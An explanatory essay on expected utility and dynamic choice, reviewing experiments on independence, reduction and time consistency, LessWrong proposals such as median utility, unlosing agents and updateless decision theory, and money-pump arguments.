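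There were good reasons to expect that surviving a risk would affect people's later choices, but they pointed in different directions. If people care about risks they have already run, as Machina thinks an agent who violates independence should, then those who show the common ratio effect should gamble more after surviving. But people who have just been lucky may feel that they shouldn't push their luck, and the long run of squares was included partly to strengthen this feeling. Cubitt and colleagues found no evidence that separability failed. The two tendencies might have cancelled out, but three earlier experiments had also found more evidence against other principles of dynamic choice than against separability. Most people don't seem to behave like Machina's agent, though such an agent may be perfectly rational.

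### Does commitment change the choice?

Later experiments on timing independence disagree. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, asked 40 students to bid for the right to play three problems, each in three equivalent versions. In the first version, the player chose after a chance event; in the second, the player had to commit before it; and the third offered ready-made lotteries. Average bids for the commitment version were only 52% to 62% of those for the other two versions, and the bids for those two didn't differ significantly.

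This looks like a large effect, but the bids are strangely high. In one problem, the better plan gave a 6% chance of £40, worth £2.40 on average. The students bid an average of £7.77 for choosing late, £4.06 for committing and £6.99 for the ready-made lotteries. People who offer three times the average winnings for a gamble may not have worked out what it was worth to them. Hey and Paradiso also point out that disliking a version of a problem is different from choosing differently in it. The students may just have found planning a nuisance, like Ergin and Sarver's diner, who would rather order after the coin toss.

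Hopfensitz and van Winden's result was the opposite of the one in the 1998 experiment. They gave each of 192 students €15 to divide between a safe project, which returned the money, and a risky one, which was equally likely to return two and a half times the investment or nothing. Some students also faced a one-in-three risk of losing everything, whatever they chose.

| Risk of losing everything | Average share put in the risky project |
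|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Resolved before the student invests | 61% |
| Resolved after investing, before the project's result | 66% |
| Resolved after the project's result | 62% |

The difference between 52% and 66% is statistically significant, so the isolation effect, in which people ignore a risk that applies to both projects, didn't hold. The difference between 61% and 66% isn't significant, so the experiment didn't reject timing independence. But those two groups had only 48 and 39 students, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of timing. Students could also choose any division between the projects instead of picking one of two options. The clearest change was in the share of students who put everything into the risky project, which rose from 5% without the extra risk to about 23% with it.

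Evidence from other types of problem favours the 1998 result. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared people's plans for taking risks with their later decisions, using brokerage records and two preregistered experiments, and found that the two differed in both settings. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, had people bet on an urn before and after receiving a signal about it. Most of those who disliked betting on unknown odds broke dynamic consistency, separability or both, and they were more likely to keep separability than dynamic consistency. Overall, people who can't keep both seem more inclined to drop their plans than to let past events affect their choices.

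### The same marbles, listed differently

Unlike these experiments, Schmidt and Seidl's isolates the effect of description, which may explain much of the common ratio effect. In 2013 they had 162 undergraduates in Kiel each answer one of four questionnaires. Draws from an urn of 100 numbered marbles decided what the students won.

The first questionnaire offered €3 for sure or €4 if the marble was numbered 1 to 80. Another put a first draw with a 25% chance of success in front of this choice. The remaining two both offered €3 for marbles 1 to 25 or €4 for marbles 1 to 20. They differed only in how they listed the losing marbles for the €4 option:

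- Split: marbles 21 to 25 pay nothing, and marbles 26 to 100 pay nothing.
- Merged: marbles 21 to 100 pay nothing.

Every marble pays the same in both lists. Treating the lists alike is called coalescing, and it is one of the least demanding forms of description invariance. Under the textbook definition, both lists are the same lottery, with a 20% chance of €4 and an 80% chance of nothing.

Schmidt and Seidl found that coalescing failed systematically. The students' choices shifted when the two lines of losing marbles were combined into one. Compound independence held, so adding the first draw made no systematic difference. Reduction also held, as long as the one-stage version kept the losing marbles on two lines. As far as a comparison of groups can establish, the same people respect the independence axiom under one layout and violate it under the other. Whether they "satisfy independence"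 therefore depends on how the marbles are listed, which makes this a failure of the consistency hypothesis and not just of an axiom.

The result also casts doubt on earlier comparisons. To get from Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage problem to their one-stage problem, we have to multiply the probabilities and then merge the two ways of winning nothing. If people choose differently in the two problems, either step could be responsible. The 1998 experiment had no split version, so it couldn't separate their effects either.

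Each questionnaire went to only about 40 students, though, so "held" means that no clear difference appeared. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment in which people violated reduction. The probabilities that researchers choose may partly explain the conflict. In *When Allais meets Ulysses*, an experiment in which each subject faced several versions, the level of the probabilities played an important role in violations of both reduction and dynamic consistency.

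Experiments on the Allais paradox support Schmidt and Seidl. In 2004, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum had already traced most of the effect to coalescing. Birnbaum and Schmidt, in *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form*, found that the pattern can even reverse when the options' outcomes are split into matching lines.

### Asking again four weeks later

Halevy tested the time half of the hypothesis with no gambles among the options, so any inconsistency in the answers is hard to attribute to a failure of independence or reduction. His subjects were first-year economics students in Vancouver who had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so they didn't need to make an extra trip to collect a later payment. Each of his three questions gave them a list of choices between $100 and a payment one week later, which ranged from $99 to $110. The $100 was available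 immediately in the first question and in four weeks in the second. In the third, asked once the four weeks had passed, it was again available immediately. The line on which a student switched to the later payment gives the smallest amount that would persuade them to wait.

Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 66 (56%) were stationary, 53 (45%) were time invariant and 56 (48%) were time consistent. Any two of these properties imply the third, so each student satisfied all three, exactly one or none. A second experiment with 59 students gave similar results.

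| Properties satisfied | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

Economists usually attribute broken plans to a steady bias towards the present, like that of the agent that is always impatient about the present. Only three of the 117 students fit that description. The 25 who satisfied only stationarity are a bigger problem for this explanation, because an experimenter who tested them only on the first day would have found no inconsistency, yet they changed their answers four weeks later.

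The students in the last two rows are the ones relevant to the consistency hypothesis. They fail both time invariance and time consistency, so no single ranking fits their choices under either labelling of dates. They make up 42% of the main group and 47% of the second. Some of them may have switched one line higher or lower because they were nearly indifferent. If we ignore differences of $1, the shares fall to 31% and 32%.

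Halevy's payment method raises the same worry as before. In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's early or late answer would count, so a cautious student might have given the same answer twice as a hedge. In the second experiment, only the late answer counted for the payments in question, and students were nearly as consistent. A harder problem is that nobody answered the same list twice on the same day, so we can't tell how many of the remaining changes, if any, came from carelessness.

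Other failures have an innocent explanation. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, even when waiting a week would have brought $110. Only four of them were time invariant. A student who has run out of cash by the fourth week has a new reason to want the money immediately, and may not have foreseen it. Among the other 92 students, 55% were time consistent. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015) warns that when people are short of cash, a failure of stationarity or time consistency isn't enough to identify a bias towards the present.

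### How much of this is noise?

People's mistakes can look like violations of independence. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 14,909 observations from 143 experimental designs and found that the size of the effect depends systematically on how researchers set up the experiment. One possible reason, which they take from the economist Graham Loomes, is that dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. The options in the second choice are then closer in value, so people are more likely to pick the wrong one by mistake.

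Suppose everyone maximises expected utility and truly prefers the 3,000 option in both pairs, but slips 10% of the time in the first choice and 40% of the time in the second. Then 36% of people will show the common ratio pattern and only 6% will show its reverse. This looks like a systematic violation of independence, even though everyone's true preferences satisfy it. Such slips can pull a majority down towards half, but they can't turn it into a minority as long as people choose correctly more often than not.

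The size of the prizes matters as well. Schmidt and Seidl describe several experiments in which the Allais pattern became much rarer with small real payments. In one of them, by John Conlisk, the pattern was just as rare with small imaginary payments, which suggests that people were responding to the amount rather than to whether the money was real.

In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Quah and Kariv (2021) test all the axioms together and look at each person separately. For most of their subjects, departures from independence were statistically significant but minor compared with departures from ordering, which requires a person's choices to fit a single ranking, or from monotonicity, which requires people to prefer more to less. If this is typical, decades of research on independence have focused on the smaller departures from the theory.

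### Savage's lunch

Maurice Allais, who devised the paradox, would not have accepted that any of this shows who is rational. Mongin (2017) argues that Allais meant it as an argument about the "rational man" and not the "real man". On this reading, counting how many people give the Allais answers is beside the point, because Allais thought a rational person could give them. So is counting how many people keep their plans. Halevy's student with no cash in week four and the student in Kiel who is swayed by an extra line of losing marbles both violate some form of the consistency hypothesis. Most of us would excuse only the first, but justifying that requires an argument about reasons, which the data don't contain.

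At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais had Savage answer about 20 questions over lunch. By Allais's account, every answer was incompatible with the axioms of Savage's own theory. Savage kept the axioms and argued that a different layout of the same lotteries would have prevented his mistake, while Allais took the answers as evidence against the axioms.

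## Building procedures that escape expected utility

Savage treated his answers over lunch as mistakes. Other people, many of them on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, have deliberately designed procedures that depart from expected utility. Some of these procedures break an axiom, while others drop part of the consistency hypothesis but still produce records of choices that satisfy every axiom.

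### Choosing one policy by its median

A policy says what to do in every situation that may arise. Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, proposes that an agent list all the policies it could follow and adopt the one with the best median result. We can take a policy's median to be the highest result that it has at least an even chance of reaching or beating. To find it, the agent only has to rank the possible results from worst to best. It doesn't need to know how far apart they are, which is the information that gambles add in the theorem.

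Armstrong wants to stop tiny chances of enormous prizes from dominating a decision. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at £2 and doubles with every tail. The average prize is infinite, because each possible length of the game adds £1 to it. But the player has an even chance of winning £4 or more, so the median is £4. An agent that uses the median refuses Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens an astronomically large harm by magic. As one commenter points out, an agent that maximises expected utility can refuse too, if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be for it.

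Ranking policies by their medians is complete and transitive, but Armstrong grants that it breaks the other two axioms. Continuity requires some gamble between £1 and nothing to be as good as a sure 30p, but every such gamble has a median of either £1 or nothing. Independence fails because the agent's preference can reverse when both options become less likely by the same factor. The agent prefers a 60% chance of £5, which has a median of £5, to a sure £4. If each option is available only with probability 80%, the first becomes a 48% chance of £5, with a median of nothing, and the second becomes an 80% chance of £4, with a median of £4, so the agent now prefers the second.

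Armstrong thinks this hardly matters. He argues that independence doesn't apply, because the agent makes only a single "ultra-choice" of a policy. He also expects a policy that covers many decisions to have a median close to its mean, so that the agent will usually act much like an expected utility maximiser.

He illustrates this with a repeated deal. Suppose an agent can pay £0.40 for a 45% chance of £1. The deal gains £0.05 on average, but it loses more often than it wins. If several independent deals are available, the medians are as follows.

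| Deals taken | Median number of wins | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −£0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | £0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | −£0.20 |
| 4 | 2 | £0.40 |
| 99 | 45 | £5.40 |
| 100 | 45 | £5.00 |

The agent refuses a single deal. If it must take either all of a hundred deals or none, it takes them all, because the median gain is £5. It then has about an 82% chance of ending up ahead. If it can choose the number in advance, it takes 99, which saves a stake without lowering the median number of wins. If it can also stop partway, it does better still by stopping as soon as it is £6 ahead, because it has a slightly better than even chance of getting that far.

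An agent can refuse one deal and accept a hundred of them while maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Suppose it counts each pound lost, relative to its starting wealth, as two. A deal with a 45% chance of gaining £0.60 and a 55% chance of losing £0.40 is then worth 0.45 × 0.60 − 0.55 × 0.80 = −0.17, so the agent refuses it. A hundred deals together are worth about 4.6, because they are unlikely to lose money overall, so it accepts them.

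Armstrong had proved a more general result in 2009. He replaced independence with a weaker axiom, under which a gamble whose results hardly vary is about as good as getting its average for certain. Such an agent might refuse to stake $1 on a coin toss that pays $2.50, yet agree to fifty such bets in a row. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that this works only when winnings add up, and that investments usually compound. Suppose that each round, a coin toss either raises an investor's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Wealth grows by 5% a round on average, but a win and a loss together leave the investor with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what they had. After 100 rounds, an initial £100 has a mean of about £13,000 and a median of about 50p, and more rounds widen the gap.

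Seat belts are a harder test. Suppose a trip without one carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and someone makes 40,000 trips. Never wearing a seat belt gives a 33% chance of dying. Since this is below half, the policy with the best median is never to wear one. Armstrong agrees that this is ridiculous, but replies that people face many other dangers. With 200,000 risks of the same size, ignoring them all would give an 86% chance of death. The best policy is then to take precautions against about 130,000 of them, which brings the chance of death to just under half. Including injuries as possible results makes the agent even more careful.

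A critic in the comments replies that the agent still gains nothing by improving a result that is already in the worse half. A house fire, for example, is unlikely and is a bad result with or without insurance, so paying the premium only lowers the median slightly. Armstrong answers that we should consider all of a person's financial decisions together. The critic concedes that this can help when the future is uncertain enough. With a 49% chance of death, for instance, the median falls among the worst fiftieth of the lives in which the agent survives. But the critic still thinks a rule that gets an easy problem wrong in isolation is a bad rule.

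The agent also has to keep to its policy without recalculating. With two deals available, taking both has a median gain of £0.20. But after the first deal, an agent that recalculates the median for the one remaining deal refuses it, whether it won or lost the first. So it takes just one deal, which it would have refused at the start. To avoid this, Armstrong's agent has to take the second deal because it planned to before the first. It gives up separability, as Machina's agent does.

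### A utility function for the chosen policy

Armstrong remarks that there is "almost certainly" a utility function such that maximising it amounts to following the chosen policy. We can check this by constructing one. Let k be the best median that any available policy achieves. Every result of k or more has utility 1, and every other result has utility 0. A policy's expected utility is then its chance of reaching k.

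1. Some policy has median k, so it has at least an even chance of reaching k.
2. The policy with the highest expected utility has at least as good a chance, so its median is at least k.
3. No policy has a median above k, so the median of this policy is exactly k.

Maximising this step-shaped function therefore always selects a policy with the best median. If only one policy has the best median, we can drop Armstrong's "almost". But suppose two policies tie with a median of £5, and one has a 54% chance of reaching £5 while the other has a 60% chance. The median agent is indifferent between them, although the second has higher expected utility under the step function. If the agent happens to pick the first, we need a different function.

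The couple who toss a coin between Cardiff and Amsterdam can reveal a violation of independence in a single choice. The median agent can't, because it never ranks a toss between two policies strictly above both of them. If the toss has at least an even chance of reaching k, so does at least one of the policies.

However, the position of the step depends on the menu. The step is at £5 when the agent chooses between a 60% chance of £5 and a sure £4, but at £4 when both options are behind the 80% gate. No single utility function fits both choices, because they require contradictory inequalities. If u(£0) = 0, the first choice requires 0.6u(£5) > u(£4), and the second requires 0.8u(£4) > 0.48u(£5), which simplifies to u(£4) > 0.6u(£5).

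So the median rule breaks independence and continuity while keeping a single ranking of whole policies that doesn't change with the wording or the date. An agent that chooses once from one menu never makes the second choice that would expose the violation, so Armstrong is right that nobody could catch it contradicting itself. The axiom still applies, because it constrains the agent's ranking, which also covers menus that the agent never meets. The commenter Alex Mennen adds that such an agent can waste money across two possible scenarios even if it makes only one choice in each.

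### Remembering past choices

Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, describes reading about an agent that pays a penny at 11:59 to get B instead of A, and another penny at 12:01 to switch back. She was impressed but not convinced, because she wondered whether an agent could violate the axiom only when nobody can exploit it.

Armstrong's *Model of unlosing agents* (2014) describes a procedure of roughly this kind. Suppose an agent leans towards A over B, B over C, and C over A, and will pay £1 for each improvement. It starts with A, pays £1 to switch to C, and pays another £1 to switch to B. Someone then offers to swap B for A for a further £1. The agent leans towards A, but it remembers that it started with A and would have paid £3 in total to get it back, so it refuses and keeps B.

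In Armstrong's formal version, the agent keeps a record of its decisions and a set U of all the utility functions that fit the record. At each new decision it follows three steps:

1. Rule out any option that would leave U empty.
2. Among the remaining options, choose the one that conflicts least with its leanings.
3. Add the choice to the record, and remove from U any function that no longer fits.

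The first step always leaves at least one option, because each function in U ranks some option highest, and choosing that option keeps the function in U. After any finite number of decisions, the agent has therefore behaved exactly like one that maximises a function in U.

This alone doesn't stop the agent from going round the cycle. "A with £3 less" is a different outcome from A, so a utility function could rank it above everything else. Armstrong suggests excluding "really stupid utilities" from the start, such as a preference for losing money to certain people at certain times. If U contains only functions that prefer more money to less, the procedure blocks the cycle. Any function that fits the first two trades ranks "B with £2 less" above "C with £1 less", "C with £1 less" above A, and A above "A with £3 less". No such function fits the third trade, so accepting it would empty U.

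The final ranking depends on the order of the questions. Here are two possible histories for agents with the same leanings, ignoring money.

| Order of questions | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, then B or C, then A or C | A | B | A | A, B, C |
| B or C, then A or C, then A or B | B | C | B | B, C, A |

In each row, the agent answers the first two questions according to its leanings, and its record then determines the third answer. Each row fits a utility function, so neither violates any axiom. But the agent picks A from the menu {A, B} in the first history and B in the second, so its choice C(X; d, t, h) depends on h. This procedure therefore violates the part of the consistency hypothesis about history, but it can satisfy all four axioms within any history that actually occurs.

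The guarantee covers only finite records of choices. Suppose the agent prefers B to A, but prefers a gamble between A and C to B whenever the chance of C is above zero. A utility function can fit any finite number of these choices by setting B's utility slightly above A's. No utility function can fit all of them, because together they violate continuity.

A commenter with the username Unnamed shows that an agent that refuses the last trade may already have lost money. Suppose an agent with these leanings gets A, B or C at random and then has two chances to pay $1 to switch to the thing it leans towards. It pays both times, because neither switch returns it to the thing it started with. It ends with B if it started with A, C if it started with B, and A if it started with C. It still has a one-third chance of getting each thing, but it has $2 less.

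Armstrong replies that the agent would choose the free draw over the same draw minus $2 if offered that choice directly. He takes the example as a reason to break cycles early, and says an agent that looked ahead could do so. Mennen answers that such an agent would be maximising expected utility. This seems right if the agent breaks every cycle and makes its leanings between gambles fit one utility function before it starts. The procedure differs from expected utility maximisation only if the agent leaves some of this until later.

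Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, objects that consistency isn't worth pursuing for its own sake. He argues that an agent should find the right utility function and maximise it, and consistency will follow. Armstrong answers that we don't yet know the right function but still have to make decisions. He is thinking of an AI system that is still learning what people value. Even so, he worries that strict consistency could lock in the system's early decisions, so he prefers an agent that is only "mainly unlosing".

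Fallenstein herself gave up on the idea. Suppose someone who wants to save as many lives as possible has to choose between rescue plans at 12:01. Remembering what they could have chosen at 11:59 might protect them from exploitation, but she doubts that it could affect which plan is better.

### One choice between tables of answers

Fallenstein also takes seriously the thought behind Armstrong's single choice. In a laboratory, we can give people ten similar choices between small lotteries and ask them to be consistent, but nobody will face ten similar choices about how to save the world. A perfect reasoner could write a lookup table listing what it would do in every conceivable situation. It would then face only one choice, between possible tables, and it isn't obvious what consistency would require of it.

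She answers that real agents can't write such a table, so they need general principles. She imagines handing the job to a powerful AI system that can survey all possible tables but needs a formula for picking the best one. We can't rule out any menu of options in advance, so the formula has to work for all of them. She disagrees with Armstrong here because she wants a ranking that would be right for any menu, while he needs a policy only for the one his agent will actually face.

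She then gives an argument for independence. Omega, a powerful being common in such puzzles, will toss a fair coin on Saturday and invites bets by post. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that urgent business will call Omega away, in which case it will cancel the game and send every player a book worth about $60. Heads is the better bet if the game goes ahead, and the bet makes no difference if it doesn't, so Fallenstein concludes that we should bet on heads.

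The median agent doesn't follow this reasoning. Without the risk of cancellation, its median outcome is $10,000 if it bets on heads and $100 if it bets on tails, so it bets on heads. With the risk, a bet on heads gives a 3% chance of the book and a 48.5% chance each of $10,000 and $1. The median outcome is then the book, and it is also the book for a bet on tails, so a 3% chance of cancellation makes the agent indifferent between trying to win $10,000 and trying to win $100.

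*On The Independence Axiom* accepts that independence is "very nearly trivially true" for an agent that chooses between complete plans. But the median agent chooses between complete plans and still violates the axiom. In the Omega example, independence is supported by the idea that we can judge the bet separately for the case where the game goes ahead. That idea is very convincing when only money is at stake. The couple who value fairness would reject it, though, because they care about the chances each had, including those that came to nothing.

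### Keeping to the policy chosen before looking

Omega also appears in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. In one version, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for £100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent £10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose Omega predicts perfectly, and the coin lands tails. Should the agent pay?

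Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × £10,000 − ½ × £100 = £4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying just loses £100. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that agents following either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay at that point, although before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to. The article adds that this gives an AI system a reason to rewrite itself, which is risky.

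Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a procedure that pays. Most agents discard the possibilities that an observation rules out. Wei Dai's agent is a program that takes the observation as an input but keeps those possibilities. For each output it could give, it considers how all the possible worlds would turn out, including those where Omega predicts that output. It then gives the output with the highest expected utility.

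McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out a version in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. The expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E),

where E runs over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy before it receives any input and then looks up its response. Choosing all the responses together is useful when they have to fit each other. For example, two copies of a program might receive the inputs 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they give different outputs. Neither output is better on its own, but the policy "A for 1, B for 2" wins every time.

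An agent that uses this formula satisfies all four axioms in its ranking of policies, but it drops separability. It would refuse if someone simply asked it for £100, yet it agrees after Omega's toss lands tails, even though in both cases it can only lose the £100 or keep it. As with the disappointed agent that keeps to its plans, whether it also violates the consistency hypothesis depends on whether the menu contains whole policies or only the outcomes that are still possible.

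The agent doesn't violate independence by preferring to keep £100 rather than lose it while also preferring the policy that risks losing it. The axiom only covers mixtures that are otherwise the same, and these policies also differ on heads, where the policy of paying wins £10,000 and the policy of refusing wins nothing.

In Hammond's trees, the agent's choice after one result of a coin toss can't affect what happens after another. The expected utility of a policy is then the average of its expected utilities after each result, weighted by the results' probabilities:

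EU(f) = p·EU(f after heads) + (1 − p)·EU(f after tails).

An agent that maximises expected utility can maximise the two parts separately, so it makes the same choices in these trees whether it settles its policy at the start or waits for the coin. The choices differ only when the branches affect each other, as they do through Omega's predictions.

Choosing a policy once is therefore compatible with expected utility but doesn't require it. Each policy leads to a lottery, and the agent can rank the lotteries in any way it likes before picking the best. Armstrong's proposal, for example, is an updateless procedure with medians, as he confirmed when a commenter asked.

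The couple who value fairness and rank plans by the product of the two cities' chances could also choose this way. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only flights to Cardiff will be available. Here are three policies for the other 40% of cases, when the couple can choose freely.

| If both cities are available | Chance of Cardiff | Chance of Amsterdam | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Cardiff | 100% | 0% | 0 |
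| Toss a coin | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Go to Amsterdam | 60% | 40% | 0.24 |

The best policy is to go to Amsterdam whenever they can. But if they ignored the flights that might have been unavailable and started afresh, they would toss a coin. Like McAllister's agent, they choose their policy once and keep to it, but their ranking violates independence.

Scott Garrabrant, another LessWrong writer, goes further in a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, calling expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for it assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies this assumption with consequentialism, which this report calls separability.

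Garrabrant's description fits Hammond's derivation, which fails without separability. It fits less well with Samuelson's argument about left and right shoes, because a lottery gives only one of its prizes whether or not anyone has observed anything. Even if every argument for independence failed, updateless agents could still satisfy the axiom. McAllister's agent keeps its plans and maximises expected utility, although *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that the most stable agents may be precisely those that violate the axiom.

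Before the updateless proposal, Wei Dai had already noticed in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that the axiom doesn't seem to make sense for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who or where one is in the world. Samuelson's shoes suggest why. Suppose a machine has copied someone, and neither copy knows which one it is. Each has an even chance of being the copy that gets the left shoe, and the other copy gets the right shoe. Both shoes exist in the same world, so they can complement each other.

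The updateless proposal followed about two months later and still used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, such as what a program will output. Wei Dai called this a "temporary placeholder" until someone solved that problem, and wrote years later, in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, that the problem was still open.

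## Judging what it costs to drop the assumption

An agent that does not maximize expected utility may be vulnerable to a money pump, a sequence of offers that leads it to pay for something it could have had for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such sequences to argue that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms. He requires the agent to know the whole sequence in advance, since anyone can lose money to a dealer who knows more than they do.

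The best-known money pump works on circular preferences, as in the cycle of trades that Armstrong's unlosing agent refuses to complete. A money pump against violations of independence needs a chance event partway through the trades.

### Three agents at the gate

The disappointed agent prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers the gamble when both are behind a gate with a 25% chance of opening. The "safe ticket" pays 3,000 if the gate opens, and is worth 429 to the agent. The "risky ticket" gives the 80% chance of 4,000 if the gate opens, and is worth 444.

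Suppose the agent holds the safe ticket, and a dealer offers to swap it for the risky one for a fee of 10. If the gate then opens, the dealer will offer to replace the 80% chance with a sure 3,000 for another 10. An agent that accepts both offers ends up with what the safe ticket would have paid, minus 10 if the gate stays shut or 20 if it opens.

*On The Independence Axiom* credits Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* with distinguishing three ways to handle such a problem:

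- A naive agent picks the plan that looks best and starts on it, without asking whether it will finish. It buys the risky ticket, intending to keep it. When the gate opens, it plans afresh and pays for the 3,000.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices. It sees that it would switch back, so it keeps the safe ticket and pays nothing.
- A resolute agent buys the risky ticket and refuses the second offer. It has paid 10, but for a ticket it prefers.

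So foresight stops this pump, but in Gustafsson's version it harms the agent. The agent starts with the risky ticket, and if the gate opens, the dealer will let it swap the ticket for the 3,000 at no charge. Before the agent learns whether the gate will open, the dealer offers to cancel that later swap for a fee of 10.

The sophisticated agent knows that it would take the 3,000, so refusing to pay would in effect leave it with the safe ticket, worth 429. It pays because the risky ticket less 10 is worth more to it, at 434. However the gate and the gamble turn out, it ends up 10 worse off than if it had refused both offers, which would have let it keep the risky ticket for free.

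| Agent | Starts with the safe ticket | Starts with the risky ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays 10, and 10 more if the gate opens | Pays nothing, and takes the 3,000 if the gate opens |
| Sophisticated | Pays nothing | Pays 10 |
| Resolute | Pays 10 for a ticket it prefers | Pays nothing |

Ihor's *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) at first claimed that sophisticated agents were immune to money pumps. In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that they are not, on the usual definition, because they sometimes pay for something they could have kept for free. Ihor accepted this and added a note to the essay, which now defends only resolute choice as a way to avoid money pumps.

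The disappointed agent would pay only a small sum, at most 16, which is the difference in value between the two tickets. But if an agent has circular preferences, Gustafsson can extend the sequence until the agent pays over a million dollars.

He has a separate money pump for people who give the typical answers to the Allais paradox. In a version with the paradox's numbers, a fair coin decides which of two gambles the person holds. Heads gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and tails gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. After the toss, the dealer charges $2 to replace the first gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, or the second with a sure $1 million. The person accepts in either case. But the chances before the toss are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, with or without the switches, so switching only costs the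 person $2. Someone who foresees this will pay $1 before the toss to make the dealer go away, although they could have turned down every offer.

An agent that rejects reduction and values gambles one stage at a time would consider the $2 well spent. Each switch improves one side of the toss, so the agent ranks the whole two-stage gamble higher and is willing to pay, even though the $2 does not improve the final chances. At the gate, this agent pays nothing from either starting point, because it values the safe ticket more highly throughout.

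### One choice in each scenario

Armstrong's median agent chooses a policy once, so a dealer has no later choice to exploit. In the comments on *Median utility rather than mean?*, Alex Mennen replied with an example that requires only one choice in each of two scenarios. In scenario X, the agent picks A or B and gets it. In scenario Y, which is twice as likely, the agent picks A or B and has an even chance of getting its pick or C. The agent prefers A in X and B in Y, and will pay a small fee for its choice in each scenario.

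| | Chance of the scenario | Choice the agent pays for | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/3 | A | B |
| Y | 2/3 | B, otherwise C | A, otherwise C |
| Overall result | | 1/3 each of A, B and C, less the fee | 1/3 each of A, B and C |

The agent pays for a set of chances that the opposite choices would have given it for free.

The same thing happens to the disappointed agent if X is the choice between 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000, Y is the choice between the two tickets, and Y is four times as likely as X. The options it chooses give it a 20% chance of 3,000 and a 16% chance of 4,000 overall, and so do the options it rejects. The chances of X and Y, one fifth and four fifths, are the weights we used earlier to show that no utility function fits its pooled record of choices. Whenever a record of strict choices fits no utility function, we can use the weights that prove it as the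 chances of separate scenarios and charge a fee in each. An agent whose choices all fit one utility function can't lose money in this way, because its chosen options have a higher average expected utility than the rejected ones, even after a small enough fee.

An agent that chooses whole policies would not make Mennen's mistake if it ranks policies by their final chances and prefers more money to less. It would compare "A in X, B in Y" with "B in X, A in Y" before learning which scenario it was in, notice that only the first costs money, and reject it. One commenter makes a similar point, that a policy that loses money to a pump is almost certainly inferior to one that doesn't. The "almost" is needed because of cases like the median agent. An equal fee in both scenarios lowers every result and therefore the median. But a fee that falls only on results already below the median leaves the median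 unchanged, so the agent doesn't mind wasting the money.

The agent also has to stick to the policy once the scenario arises. An agent that finds itself in X and reconsiders will pay for A, because Y can no longer happen. Within X it has no reason to regret this, since it paid for something it preferred. The payment looks wasteful only to someone who still cares about both scenarios.

### What a pump assumes

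None of this is part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which connects four axioms with a utility function and contains nothing about fees. No theorem says that every agent without a utility function will pay for what it could have had for free, or that an agent that would do so is irrational. Gustafsson's argument about the gate needs premises of its own:

- If the agent prefers one thing to another, it will pay at least some small sum to get it.
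- It predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
- It satisfies separability, so that only what can still happen matters at each choice.
- A rational agent doesn't knowingly pay a dealer for what it could have kept for free.
- Preferences that would force a mistake in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.

The last premise counts against even an agent that will never meet a dealer. Armstrong, by contrast, wants a policy only for the choices his agent will actually face. A designer who knows exactly where a procedure will operate might reasonably agree with him, but few designers know that.

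The money pump at the gate also works only against agents whose strict preference reverses when both options become less likely. To reach the version of independence that the theorem requires, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. He has money pumps against agents that violate completeness or transitivity. For continuity he has only something close to a pump, in which an agent that violates the axiom will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in its chances.

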